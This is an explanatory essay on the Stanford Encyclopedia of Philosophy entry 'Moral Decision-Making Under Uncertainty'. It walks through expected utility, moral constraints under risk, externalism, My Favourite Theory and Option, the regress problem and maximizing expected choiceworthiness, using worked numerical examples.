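# The Stanford Encyclopedia Entry "Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty" by Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill

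## What the entry is and the ideas it starts from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* is a survey article on how people ought to act when they do not know everything that bears on their choice. The philosophers Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill wrote it. The encyclopedia, an open-access online reference work, lists Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024) as a new entry dated 13 March 2024. Its *What's New* (2026) list, which covers 11 August to 10 November 2026, contains no revision of the entry.

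A person can be unsure about facts or about morality. A doctor who cannot tell which of two pills will cure a patient is unsure of the facts. Someone who knows exactly how farmed hens live but cannot decide whether a hen's suffering matters as much as a human's is unsure about morality. "Moral uncertainty" refers only to the second kind, uncertainty about basic moral principles. Whether fish feel pain is a question of fact, even if the answer matters a great deal morally. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli uses "moral uncertaintism" for the view that we ought to treat the two kinds of uncertainty more or less alike, and much of the recent debate is about whether we can.

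Only the fifth of the entry's six sections is about moral uncertainty, and nearly all the tools it uses come from the earlier sections. The first section distinguishes several senses of "ought", and the second sets out expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The third is about the unpredictability of distant effects, and the fourth is about the problems that risk raises for moral prohibitions. The sixth is about tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, which are a problem both for people unsure of the facts and for people unsure of morality.

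### Jill and the three drugs

The working example comes from a 1991 paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, must decide which of three drugs to give her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

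In the objective sense of "ought", which depends on the facts alone, Jill ought to prescribe the cure, whether that is B or C. A fully informed and morally ideal Jill would do so. Tarsney and colleagues give two reasons why this cannot be the only sense that matters. We would blame Jill for prescribing B even if she got lucky and John recovered, but not for prescribing A. And the instruction "prescribe the cure" is useless to her because she cannot follow it.

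So there must be some sense in which Jill ought to prescribe A. This could be the subjective "ought", which depends on her credences, meaning her degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. It could also be the prospective "ought", Michael Zimmerman's term, which depends on what her evidence supports, whatever she believes. The two can differ when a person's beliefs do not fit the evidence.

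Philosophers disagree about whether all three senses of "ought" are genuine. Some think there is a single moral "ought" and argue over which it is, while others accept several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists Erik Carlson, Peter Graham and Julia Driver among those who give priority to the objective sense, James Hudson among those who favor the subjective, and Zimmerman and Elinor Mason among those who favor the prospective. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill mostly take no side, but they assume that some standard for judging moral choices depends on the chooser's beliefs or evidence, since most of the entry would otherwise have no subject.

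They also leave open whether the standard is one of morality or rationality. The distinction hardly matters in Jill's case, because what is rational for a conscientious doctor and what is morally right for her seem to coincide. It matters much more when the uncertainty is about morality, because a person with badly mistaken principles might act quite rationally by those principles and still do wrong.

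Jackson's case also disposes of a tempting rule, namely that when unsure you should do whatever is most likely to be what you objectively ought to do. Drug B has a 50% chance of being objectively right, on the assumption that the two are equally likely to be the cure, and so does drug C. Drug A has no chance at all, since Jill knows that one of the others would be better. The rule would have her pick B or C at random and kill John half the time. Even a much weaker principle gets into difficulty. It seems safe to say that if you are certain you objectively ought to do something, then you ought to do it. Yet Jill is certain that she objectively ought *not to prescribe A*, and prescribing A is what she ought to do. (A close relative of the failed rule, My Favourite Option, returns in the debate over moral uncertainty.)

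### Weighing probability against seriousness

What the rule leaves out is how bad the bad outcome is. Expected utility theory puts it back in. Each option has possible outcomes, each outcome has a probability, and each also has a number, its utility, which is higher the more reason there is to bring that outcome about. The expected utility of an option A is the sum

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O is the outcome of A)

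over every possible outcome O, and one ought to choose an option for which this sum is highest. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry a perfect cure has a utility of +100, a partial cure +90 and John's death −100. With B and C equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Drug A scores 90 whichever of the others is the killer. It is certain not to be the best drug, and it is right all the same, because giving it up would mean staking John's life on an improvement worth ten points.

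Drug A would still be the best choice if partial relief were worth 1 point rather than a generous 90, because B and C each have an expected utility of 0 at even odds. The odds matter far more. If Jill had reason to give B a higher probability *q* of being the cure, its expected utility would be 200*q* − 100, which exceeds 90 only when *q* is above 95%. A utility of −100 also understates how bad a death is, given that completely clearing up a rash gets +100. If death were −10,000, Jill would need to be about 99.9% sure of B before prescribing it.

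The same arithmetic shows how the subjective and prospective senses can give different answers. Suppose the published trials, properly read, make it 98% likely that B is the cure, but Jill has misread them and still thinks the odds are even. B scores 96 on her evidence, so in the prospective sense she ought to prescribe it, but it scores 0 on her beliefs, so in the subjective sense she ought to prescribe A.

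A moral theory need not supply the numbers used as utilities. Mathematicians and economists have proved "representation theorems", which state that if judgements about which options are permissible meet certain structural conditions, then there is a utility function for which the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected utility. One condition is the sure thing principle, which says that if you ought to choose A supposing that some event happens, and also supposing that it does not, and you have no influence over the event, then you ought to choose A. Another is continuity, which says roughly that a tiny change in the probabilities does not make a forbidden option permissible. On this account, to say that a death has a utility of −100 is only to make a claim about the pattern of one's choices under risk.

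Tarsney and colleagues read utility as something like choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a given moral theory, so it need not mean happiness or even goodness. Those reasons can include who is acting and from what motive, which leaves the framework open in principle to people who reject consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters. A more choiceworthy outcome must have a higher utility, but an outcome twice as choiceworthy need not have twice the utility. Suppose the choice is between a sure gain of 100 units of welfare and an even chance of 250 or nothing. If utility equals welfare, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 125 to 100. If utility is the square root of welfare, the sure gain does, 10 to about 7.9. Two people who both maximize expected utility and agree that more welfare is better can therefore choose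 differently.

Ideas about risk can also change ethical views about cases without uncertainty. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism, for a fixed population, from little more than expected utility theory, impartiality, and the principle that we ought to choose an option if it gives every individual better prospects. None of these premises looks especially utilitarian at first, but anyone who rejects his conclusion has to reject one of them.

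### Distant effects and moral prohibitions

Jill's choice among three drugs had only a handful of possible outcomes, but most choices have consequences that run on for centuries. James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves consequentialists clueless about what to do. Picking up a pen with the left hand rather than the right may eventually cause more typhoons over the next thousand years, or fewer. A natural reply is that the evidence is perfectly balanced, so the two possibilities cancel out. Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for the pen but sees a harder problem where there is real evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it. Small errors in probability then matter a great deal. If a billion lives are at stake, changing the probability of losing them by one in a hundred million changes the expected number of deaths by ten, and nobody can estimate the remote effects of an ordinary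 decision that finely. There may be no precise probability to estimate, in which case each option has a range of expected values, and the ranges will often overlap. Some philosophers conclude that it is then indeterminate what one ought to do. More permissive views allow almost any option, which Andreas Mogensen considers a serious worry. Other theories give definite verdicts by building in an attitude to ambiguity, though people using them may still be unable to estimate the quantities they need. People may also never have thought of the possibilities that turn out to matter, as a Neolithic farmer could hardly have thought about the twenty-first century.

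For non-consequentialists, expected utility may be the wrong tool even when all the probabilities are known. Many of them believe in constraints, such as a rule that one must not kill an innocent person even to prevent several other killings. A constraint cannot forbid every *risk* of killing, or it would forbid driving a friend to the airport. The obvious fix is to set a limit on acceptable risk, and Jackson and Michael Smith devised a case called Two Skiers to show the problem with it. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot him. You may shoot a skier who means to kill, but never an innocent one, who has no idea what he is doing. Suppose the limit is 10% and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is then permissible, but shooting both is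 forbidden, because the risk of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. Judging each shot separately would avoid this result, but not if you have only one bullet and can hit both men with it. That single act carries the full 15% risk, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets decides whether you may save all twenty people.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the limit should apply to the risk each potential victim faces, not to the total risk. This change allows both shots, but Michael Huemer pointed out that it also favours spreading risk across more people. It would permit exposing a hundred people to a 9% risk of death each, even though someone would almost certainly die, but forbid exposing one person to an 11% risk.

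Another approach keeps expected utility but caps the value of good results. In the entry's illustration, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives then justifies a certain killing, but a risk of up to 10% can be worth running. This works less well in the skiers case. Suppose saving the first ten people is worth 85. The risk of killing one skier counts as −80, so shooting is slightly better than not shooting. The risk from shooting both counts as −160, if two wrongful killings are twice as bad as one, and the lives saved cannot be worth more than 100. You may therefore save either group but not both, however many bullets you use. The second ten people lose out because the first ten were saved, which is odd for a defender of individual rights to accept. The same cap reappears as a remedy for fanaticism, the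 thesis that a small enough chance of a large enough good can outweigh any sure one.

### Jansenists, Jesuits and Lockhart

Catholic theologians were arguing about how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century, long before the modern literature. As Tarsney and colleagues summarize the dispute, the Jansenists, a morally strict movement, held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more lenient and allowed, for instance, an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Many Jesuits went further and defended "probabilism", which allows one to follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is *more* probable. Blaise Pascal attacked them for it in his *Provincial Letters*. An opinion could count as "probable" because a recognized Doctor of the Church had approved it, which is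 not quite what decision theorists mean by the word, so it is risky to read modern credences into the dispute.

The subject then came back in scattered papers. James Greenwell wrote on abortion and "moral safety" in 1977, and Raymond Pfeiffer wrote on abortion policy in 1985. Abortion was a natural topic because a person can know all the biology and still be unsure whether a fetus has the moral standing of a child. Hudson (1989) and Edward Gracely (1996) wrote about moral uncertainty more generally. Sustained work began with Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

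### The entry's framing and its authors' own positions

Tarsney and colleagues begin from orthodox decision theory and present ethics as a series of challenges to it. This gives the survey a clear order, since each section can cover what has to change in the standard model. It also puts the burden of explanation on moral views that don't fit that model. The authors acknowledge that expected utility theory has a special affinity with maximizing consequentialism, and that it seems to leave no interesting room for acts that go beyond duty. A philosopher who started from rights, or from what people could reasonably agree to, would place that burden on different views, and might well begin with the risks that people impose on one another. The section on constraints covers some of those questions, but the authors refer readers to another entry for the main dispute among contractualists.

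Most of the entry's examples involve choices by individuals, such as a doctor, a marksman or someone deciding what to eat. Governments appear in the discussion of imposed risk. In one example, a government with a limited budget chooses between cleaner air, which would add six months to average lifespan fairly evenly, and safer roads, which would add three months on average by preventing rare but fatal accidents. A population sufficiently averse to risk might prefer safer roads. The entry does not mention AI.

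Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill also take part in the debate they survey, and they cite ten of their own works. Tarsney's three are "Intertheoretic Value Comparison" (2018), "Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice" (2019) and "Vive la Différence?" (2021), all on how to act when moral theories conflict. Thomas's three are "The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term" (2023); "Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility" (2020, with David McCarthy and Kalle Mikkola); and "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (with Nick Beckstead), which the last section draws on heavily. MacAskill's four are "Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem" (2016); "Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?" (2020, with Toby Ord); "Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons" (2020, with Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt); and the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020,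 with Bykvist and Ord).

Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill criticize their own proposals. They call the scope of the method Tarsney suggested in 2018 "quite limited", and they say that the one MacAskill proposed with Cotton-Barratt and Ord may rest on an arbitrary choice. Their commitments show in how much space they give each view. They give one paragraph to the case for externalism, the view that what one ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on one's beliefs about them. They then give one paragraph to replies and about a dozen to how to act if externalism is false.

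## Views that avoid comparing moral theories, and the regress problem

For externalists, moral uncertainty creates no special problem of choice, because the only beliefs that affect what a person ought to do are her beliefs about non-moral facts. Jill should still prescribe drug A, since she knows that B or C might kill John. Tarsney gives a more extreme example in *Metanormative Regress* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). Suppose that eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible, and slightly better for the eater than any other diet. Externalism then implies that a person ought to eat it even if good arguments have convinced her that doing so is almost certainly a serious wrong.

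Two other views give moral beliefs a small role. Under My Favourite Theory (MFT), one follows the moral theory in which one has most credence. Under My Favourite Option (MFO), one chooses the option most likely to be morally permissible. Like externalism, neither view requires intertheoretic comparisons, which compare how much is at stake in a choice according to different moral theories. Their main rival, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), does require them. Under MEC, one chooses the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across moral theories, weighted by one's credence in each theory.

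### The case for ignoring one's moral beliefs

Brian Weatherson's argument for externalism is about motives. A good person helps a lost child for the child's sake. Someone who adjusts her conduct to her credences in moral theories seems to care instead about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this *de dicto* moral motivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Weatherson thinks it shows a fetishistic concern for rightness as such, at the expense of the things that matter.

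But a person who gives up eggs because hens' suffering might matter may well be thinking about hens. Sepielli points out, in another context, that people who are certain of something act on the thing itself and not on the fact that they believe it, so they don't need to examine their own minds. The same should be true of partial belief. Weatherson's charge is harder to answer when the theories have no values in common, because someone who adds up choiceworthiness across utilitarianism and Kantianism has little left to care about except choiceworthiness.

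Elizabeth Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) starts from the claim that people are blameworthy for an act only if they subjectively ought not to have done it. If moral beliefs determine what people subjectively ought to do, then someone who is certain of a monstrous view and acts on it does what she subjectively ought to do and is blameless. Harman thinks this is plainly false. Her example is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. He knows that he is killing innocent people, and that is enough to make him blameworthy. Anne, by contrast, is blameless when she poisons her dying husband, because she has every reason to think she is giving him the cure.

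Other cases in the same paper involve partial belief. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he ought to, but some conservative speeches have left him with a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. A rule that weighs probability against seriousness requires Bob to break his promise if the wrong would be grave enough. Harman says that he should teach her, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew his reasons. Bernard, a slaveholder, is 90% sure that he must beat disobedient slaves and 10% sure that doing so is deeply wrong. Moral caution gives the right answer here, but Harman thinks it does so for the wrong reason. Bernard should refrain because he knows that he is beating captive people, whatever he thinks of abolitionism.

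Sepielli agrees that a Nazi's confidence is no excuse but denies that a rule for moral uncertainty has to depend on confidence. The rule can use what he calls epistemic probabilities, which are independent of how sure anyone is. Blame then depends on whether a person's confidence has good grounds. This deals with the fanatic who never stopped to think, but less well with a Max who has thought about morality as much as most people and has taken the opposing arguments seriously. Harman insists that there could be such a man, because ethics is hard. Sepielli would have to say that Max's view is still improbable. He admits that it is difficult to say which moral truths could serve as the evidence for others, given that all of them may be equally open to reflection.

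One could also accept everything Harman says about blame and still ask what it is *rational* for a conscientious person to do when unsure. Externalists reject this compromise. Brian Hedden denies that fundamental moral uncertainty affects what one ought to do in any interesting sense of "ought". He argues mainly that any rule sensitive to moral beliefs would have to compare stakes across theories, which he thinks cannot be done. Even if such comparisons are impossible, his argument does not establish externalism unless he also rules out MFT and MFO.

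The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry first answers all three philosophers by appealing to conscientiousness. The true moral principles are hard to discover, and people have to decide somehow. There also seems to be some merit in doing what one believes to be right, even when one is mistaken. An externalist can grant that such a person means well but deny that this affects what she ought to do, so the appeal alone settles little.

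Abelard Podgorski's argument is much harder to answer, because it describes a choice that externalism gets wrong whichever moral theory is true. Tarsney states it with numbers, which a story makes easier to follow. Suppose a friend with perfect moral judgement has left you a sealed payment order, made out either to your family or to strangers, whichever is morally right. You can post it or tear it up. You are evenly split between two moral theories. On one, a payment to your family is worth 1 and a payment to strangers is worth −2. On the other, these values are reversed. Tearing the order up is worth 0 on both.

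Since you have no idea which theory is true, you think the money is equally likely to go to either payee. Posting the order therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on each theory, so externalism implies that you should tear it up. But you know the order is made out to the right people, so posting it is certain to be worth 1. MEC gives the correct answer, because only two combinations of theory and payee are possible and posting is worth 1 in both.

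Tarsney finds this nearly decisive, though he notes that not everyone agrees. An externalist might use the probability of each outcome *given the true moral theory*, which makes posting worth 1. That brings in beliefs about how morality and the facts are connected, but it may be a small step for Harman, who already lets moral beliefs count as evidence about non-moral facts. The resulting view would be less simple than the one externalists wanted to defend.

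### Following the likeliest theory or the likeliest option

MFT fits the way many people already live. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly, as Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. MFT and MFO can require different actions. Suppose you have inherited some money. You have a 40% credence in a theory that permits only keeping it (A) and a 30% credence in each of two theories that permit only giving it away (B). A follower of MFT keeps the money, while a follower of MFO gives it away because B has a 60% chance of being permissible.

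The obvious objection to MFT is that it ignores how much is at stake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's example, you have a 49% credence that members of an animal species S have moral standing, and you could do something that would benefit a human very slightly but massively harm members of S. If the most probable theory favors the act, then under MFT you should do it, which seems reckless. MFO has the same fault, because it also ignores how wrong an act would be if it were wrong.

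Defenders of MFT can reply that calling the stakes higher on the less probable theory requires an intertheoretic comparison. Gustafsson says such comparisons seem arbitrary because moral theories do not usually include a rate for converting one theory's values into another's. (He lists Hedden among those who make this objection, which fits poorly with Hedden's own view that such comparisons are impossible.) The reply is weaker in the case of species S than in most others. If two people agree completely about human welfare and disagree only about whether these animals count, it is natural to say that one of them sees much more at stake.

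A different objection is that MFT's advice depends on how finely you divide theories. Suppose you are 90% sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and 10% sure of utilitarianism. Prioritarianism's many versions differ over how much extra weight the worse-off should get. If you split your 90% equally among thirty of them, each has 3%, and utilitarianism becomes your favorite theory. In 2014 Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this fine-grained way of counting, which treats two views as one theory only if their verdicts about what to do can never differ.

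Gustafsson still thinks the objection fails. A critic who wants to group the prioritarian theories together must have some principled way of grouping theories, and MFT could then adopt it. A critic who wants to follow the majority of one's credence is relying on MFO, which has its own problems. Gustafsson adds that if a theory contains an arbitrary number, it may deserve the lower credence that each of its versions gets. This is a fair point against any one version, but it hardly explains why a person who is 90% sure that the worse-off deserve priority should act as if they did not.

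MFO has a similar problem with how one divides options. Suppose that, of the two theories that favor giving the money away, one permits only a gift to famine relief and the other only a gift to a hospital. If we count keeping the money and the two gifts as three options, keeping the money has a 40% chance of being permissible and each gift has a 30% chance. MFO now favors keeping the money, even though only the description of the options has changed.

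MFO can also lead people in circles. Take three equally probable theories that rank three options as follows.

| Theory | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | X | Y | Z |
| T2 | Y | Z | X |
| T3 | Z | X | Y |

X is better than Y on two of the three theories, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Someone who holds X and considers one exchange at a time will therefore pay a little to swap it for Z, a little more to swap Z for Y, and a little more again to get back to X. She then has X again but less money, which is worse on every theory than keeping X.

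MFT avoids this trap, which its defenders once counted in its favor. Gustafsson then found another trap and gave up the view. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories, and a new argument is about to raise your credence in one of them to 60%, but you don't know which. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold one, worth 5 on the theory that the argument supports and 1 on the other. Under MFT, you will choose the bold option either way.

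Before the news arrives, whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so that policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under either theory. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 under both. MFT therefore commits you to a plan that is worse in expectation according to every theory you take seriously.

This objection does not rely on the comparisons that MFT's defenders reject, since each figure belongs to a single theory. You could avoid the result by making a plan in advance and sticking to it, but Gustafsson replies that a conscientious person should not ignore new moral evidence. It might also seem odd that the stakes depend on the news, but he gives a longer version of the case in which they do not.

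The problem extends well beyond MFT. Without comparisons between theories, we can say only that the two theories disagree about the choice after the news and that one is slightly more probable. It is hard to see what a rule could then recommend except following the more probable theory, which is what MFO recommends. Gustafsson concludes that MEC might still be the best approach. Its exchange rates between theories may be arbitrary, but a person who keeps them fixed will avoid this trap.

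### Uncertainty about the rule itself

People can also be unsure about MEC, MFT and MFO. If we need a rule for handling uncertainty about morality, we would seem to need another for handling uncertainty about that rule, and so on without end. This regress problem threatens every rule for handling moral uncertainty, including those that don't require comparing moral theories.

Tarsney turns it into an explicit argument for externalism in a broad sense: at least one norm applies to people whatever they believe about it. He calls a norm first-order if it depends only on a person's non-moral beliefs, and second-order if it also depends on her beliefs about what there is reason to do. MFT and MEC are second-order. A third-order norm would settle what to do when unsure between those two. The argument then runs like this:

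1. An option is rationally permissible for you only if some true norm permits it and applies to you.
2. Suppose that norms apply only to people who accept them. If you give any credence to a rival norm of the same order that forbids the option, you cannot simply act on the norm that permits it. You need a higher norm that takes your doubt into account.
3. For any option, a reasonable person has some credence, at every order, in a norm that forbids it.
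4. So a reasonable person may never do anything.
5. But reasonable people can sometimes choose rationally, so at least one norm must apply even to those who doubt it.

The argument is about ideal reasoners, for whom thinking takes no time or effort, and Tarsney extends it to everyone else, arguing that ordinary rationality approximates the ideal. Weatherson draws the stronger conclusion that the regress defeats the whole search for rational principles of this kind, leaving only first-order norms.

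Sepielli replies that uncertainty about facts leads to the same regress. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million-dollar device could deflect it. Nearly everyone would build the device, but people can doubt the rule for handling factual risk that supports building it, and then doubt the rule for handling that doubt. If guidance requires certainty at some level, externalists who accept a rule for factual risk have no natural place to stop the regress either.

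His more modest reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites, is that it is better to account for more of one's uncertainty, even if one can never account for all of it. At some point a person has to make what he calls a leap of faith. It is less reckless to leap while unsure about a rule for moral uncertainty than while unsure about morality itself, and less reckless still to leap one level higher. Tarsney finds this plausible for people with limited time and intelligence, but he does not believe that an ideal reasoner would also have to fall short of full rationality.

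Philip Trammell proved a more ambitious result in 2021. Under certain conditions, the competing rules end up agreeing about the options as one moves up the levels. To see how this can happen, suppose you are evenly split between two moral theories. A risky option is worth 100 on one theory and 0 on the other, while a safe option is worth 45 on both. You are also evenly split between an averaging rule, which scores an option at its expected value, and a cautious rule, which gives 60% of the weight to the expected value and 40% to the worst case. At each later level, you apply both rules to your uncertainty between the two scores from the level below.

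| Step | Risky option, averaging rule | Risky option, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 |
| 3 | 38 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 37.6 | 37.44 |

At the first step, the rules disagree about whether the risky option is better than the safe one. From the second step on, both rules score the risky option below 45, and its scores converge on 37.5. So you can be sure that the safe option is better while remaining unsure which rule is correct.

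The conditions Tarsney lists are demanding. You must have credence in only finitely many norms at each order. Every norm must be complete, meaning that it evaluates every option, and must score options on a shared cardinal scale. Each must also be "compromising", meaning that its score for an option always falls strictly between the highest and lowest scores from the level below. Even then, without further assumptions, Trammell's proof guarantees agreement only at infinitely high levels.

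The compromising condition matters a great deal. If the cautious rule in the illustration is replaced with one that looks only at the worst case and has a credence of 1%, the averaging rule's score for the risky option falls by 1% at every step. It drops below 45 after eleven more steps and heads towards zero, so a rule you hardly believe in decides the outcome. If you also give some credence to a rule that looks only at the best case, the scores 0 and 100 remain at every step and the rules never agree. Tarsney points out that MFT is not compromising either, and that MFO does not seem to give cardinal scores. The result is also not much use to someone who adopted MFT to avoid comparing theories, since the shared scale presupposes that such comparisons make sense.

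### Tarsney's stopping point

Tarsney's own solution, which does not appear in the encyclopedia entry, is that a single second-order norm, the enkratic principle, binds everyone, whatever they believe about it. In its simplest form, the principle is that it is irrational not to choose an option you are certain you objectively ought to choose. Tarsney generalizes it to MEC for people who are less than certain.

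The regress then ends at the second order because, on his account, being rational means responding properly to your beliefs about your objective reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an option. Someone convinced that MFT is the correct rule might conclude that rationality requires a certain act. But this is a belief about rationality, not a belief that anything counts in favor of the act, so it does not change what is rational for her.

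This concedes a good deal to externalism. A person can reject MEC for excellent reasons and still be irrational if she doesn't follow it, much as Harman's Max can sincerely reject the true morality and still be guilty. Tarsney argues that some such concession is unavoidable, because any general theory of rationality applies to people who disbelieve it, unless nobody can be wrong about what is rational. In that case, it is unclear what beliefs about rationality would be about. Weatherson had similarly pointed out that anyone who offers a theory of morality or of moral uncertainty imposes a standard that others may reject in good faith. Tarsney still holds that moral beliefs affect what it is rational to do, mainly because of Podgorski's case.

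The argument does not show that MEC is the right rule. Tarsney calls it a "plain-vanilla example" and says that a rule with a different attitude to risk, or one that ignores tiny probabilities, would serve his purpose just as well. He leans towards a weaker principle, stochastic dominance, which rules out an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one. A supporter of MFT could offer a solution with the same structure and claim that MFT is the norm that binds everyone. Ruling this out requires a separate argument that a proper response to one's reasons takes account of their strength as well as their probability.

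MEC also stops the regress only if it yields an answer. Tarsney acknowledges that unless we can compare the strength of reasons across moral theories, it is usually indeterminate which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness, except where one option is at least as good as the others on every theory. He assumes that all moral theories assign values on one universal scale, which Hedden and Gustafsson both give reasons to doubt.

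## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness and comparing what is at stake

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) applies the formula for expected utility to moral theories. Write P(Tᵢ) for a person's credence in theory Tᵢ, and Cᵢ(A) for the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of A is then

EC(A) = Σ Cᵢ(A) × P(Tᵢ)

over all the theories in which she has some credence.

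The rule's main attraction is that it takes account of stakes. Suppose you are 51% confident that an act is 1 unit better than doing nothing, and 49% confident that it is 100 units worse. Its expected choiceworthiness is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−100) = −48.49, compared with 0 for doing nothing. MEC therefore rules out the act, although MFT and MFO both favor it.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe a moral counterpart to Jill's three drugs. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She is evenly split over whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or as much as a human's. Adding up the welfare that counts on each view gives these figures:

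| Susan's choice | Chimpanzees count for nothing | Chimpanzees count fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, so a rule that allows only options permitted by at least one theory would exclude it. It still seems the right thing for Susan to do, since either alternative risks a serious wrong.

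### Is moral uncertainty like any other?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue for MEC largely by analogy with empirical uncertainty. Nobody uses one decision theory for uncertainty about biology and another for everything else, so an exception for morality would need a justification. The fact that moral truths could not have been otherwise makes it odd to speak of the chance that a theory is true, but it does not justify an exception. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, and someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

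They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. An externalist, who thinks these two kinds of uncertainty call for different rules, has to accept the odd result that Sophie might have good reason to spend a lot of money finding out which kind she has, before she learns anything more about chickens or ethics.

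The analogy is weakest for comparing value across theories, which is where MEC relies on it most. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that every outcome in a casino has a value in dollars, but moral theories have no obvious common currency. They also think that a person torn between theories should look for a good compromise, whereas under MEC the person would look for the best gamble.

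Other critics complain that MEC demands too much. Peter Singer has argued that failing to give a large part of one's income to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Since everyone agrees that giving is permissible, even a slight credence in Singer's conclusion seems enough to require it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that if Singer is wrong, there may be more reason to spend the money on oneself, so giving also carries a moral risk. They estimate that about $3,200 saves a child's life. By common sense, it would be wrong to refuse to pay that much for even a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child. They infer that not giving, if Singer is right, is at least ten times as bad as giving is if he is wrong. Someone with a 10% credence in his view should therefore give, while someone with less than 1% perhaps need not. This rough calculation can compare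 stakes across the two moral views because leaving the child to drown is wrong on both.

### Theories with no exchange rate

Often the theories share no such judgement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by killing one, and you are evenly split between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. If the four additional deaths from not killing count as 4 on utilitarianism and the killing counts as *k* on the other theory, MEC favors killing when *k* is below 4 and forbids it when *k* is above 4. Neither theory gives a value for *k* in utilitarian units, and since at least one of the theories is false, it is unclear what could fix one. Making *k* infinite would settle the matter, but then even the slightest credence in the ban would be enough for it to decide the case.

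The problem arises even when both theories assign numbers to the options. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a lottery winner choosing whether to give to a malaria charity or to close relatives. On an impartial theory with 40% credence, giving to the charity is worth 1,000 and giving to the family 10. On a theory of special obligations with 60% credence, the values are 40 and 60. Giving to the charity therefore has an expected choiceworthiness of 424, compared with 40 for giving to the family. But only the relative sizes of the gaps between a theory's numbers are meaningful, as with degrees on a thermometer. Multiplying all of the second theory's numbers by the same positive number leaves its content unchanged, and if that multiplier is above 33, giving to the family has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

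### Common ground

One way to set the exchange rate is to find something the theories agree on. Suppose you are unsure whether only welfare matters or beauty matters too. You can reasonably assume that a unit of welfare has the same value either way, so you can measure both theories in units of welfare. If replacing a fine old building with a clinic would add 10 units of welfare and destroy beauty worth 15 units, you should keep the building only if you are more than two-thirds sure that beauty matters. Susan's choice worked the same way, because both of her views gave Anne's welfare the same value.

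Sepielli and Tarsney have each proposed methods of this kind. These methods offer little help in comparing utilitarianism and Kantianism, which have no such value in common. Closely related theories, on the other hand, can have too much common ground. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note that a prioritarian might agree with a utilitarian about benefits to the rich but give more weight to benefits to the poor. Or the two might agree about benefits to the poor, while the prioritarian gives less weight to benefits to the rich.

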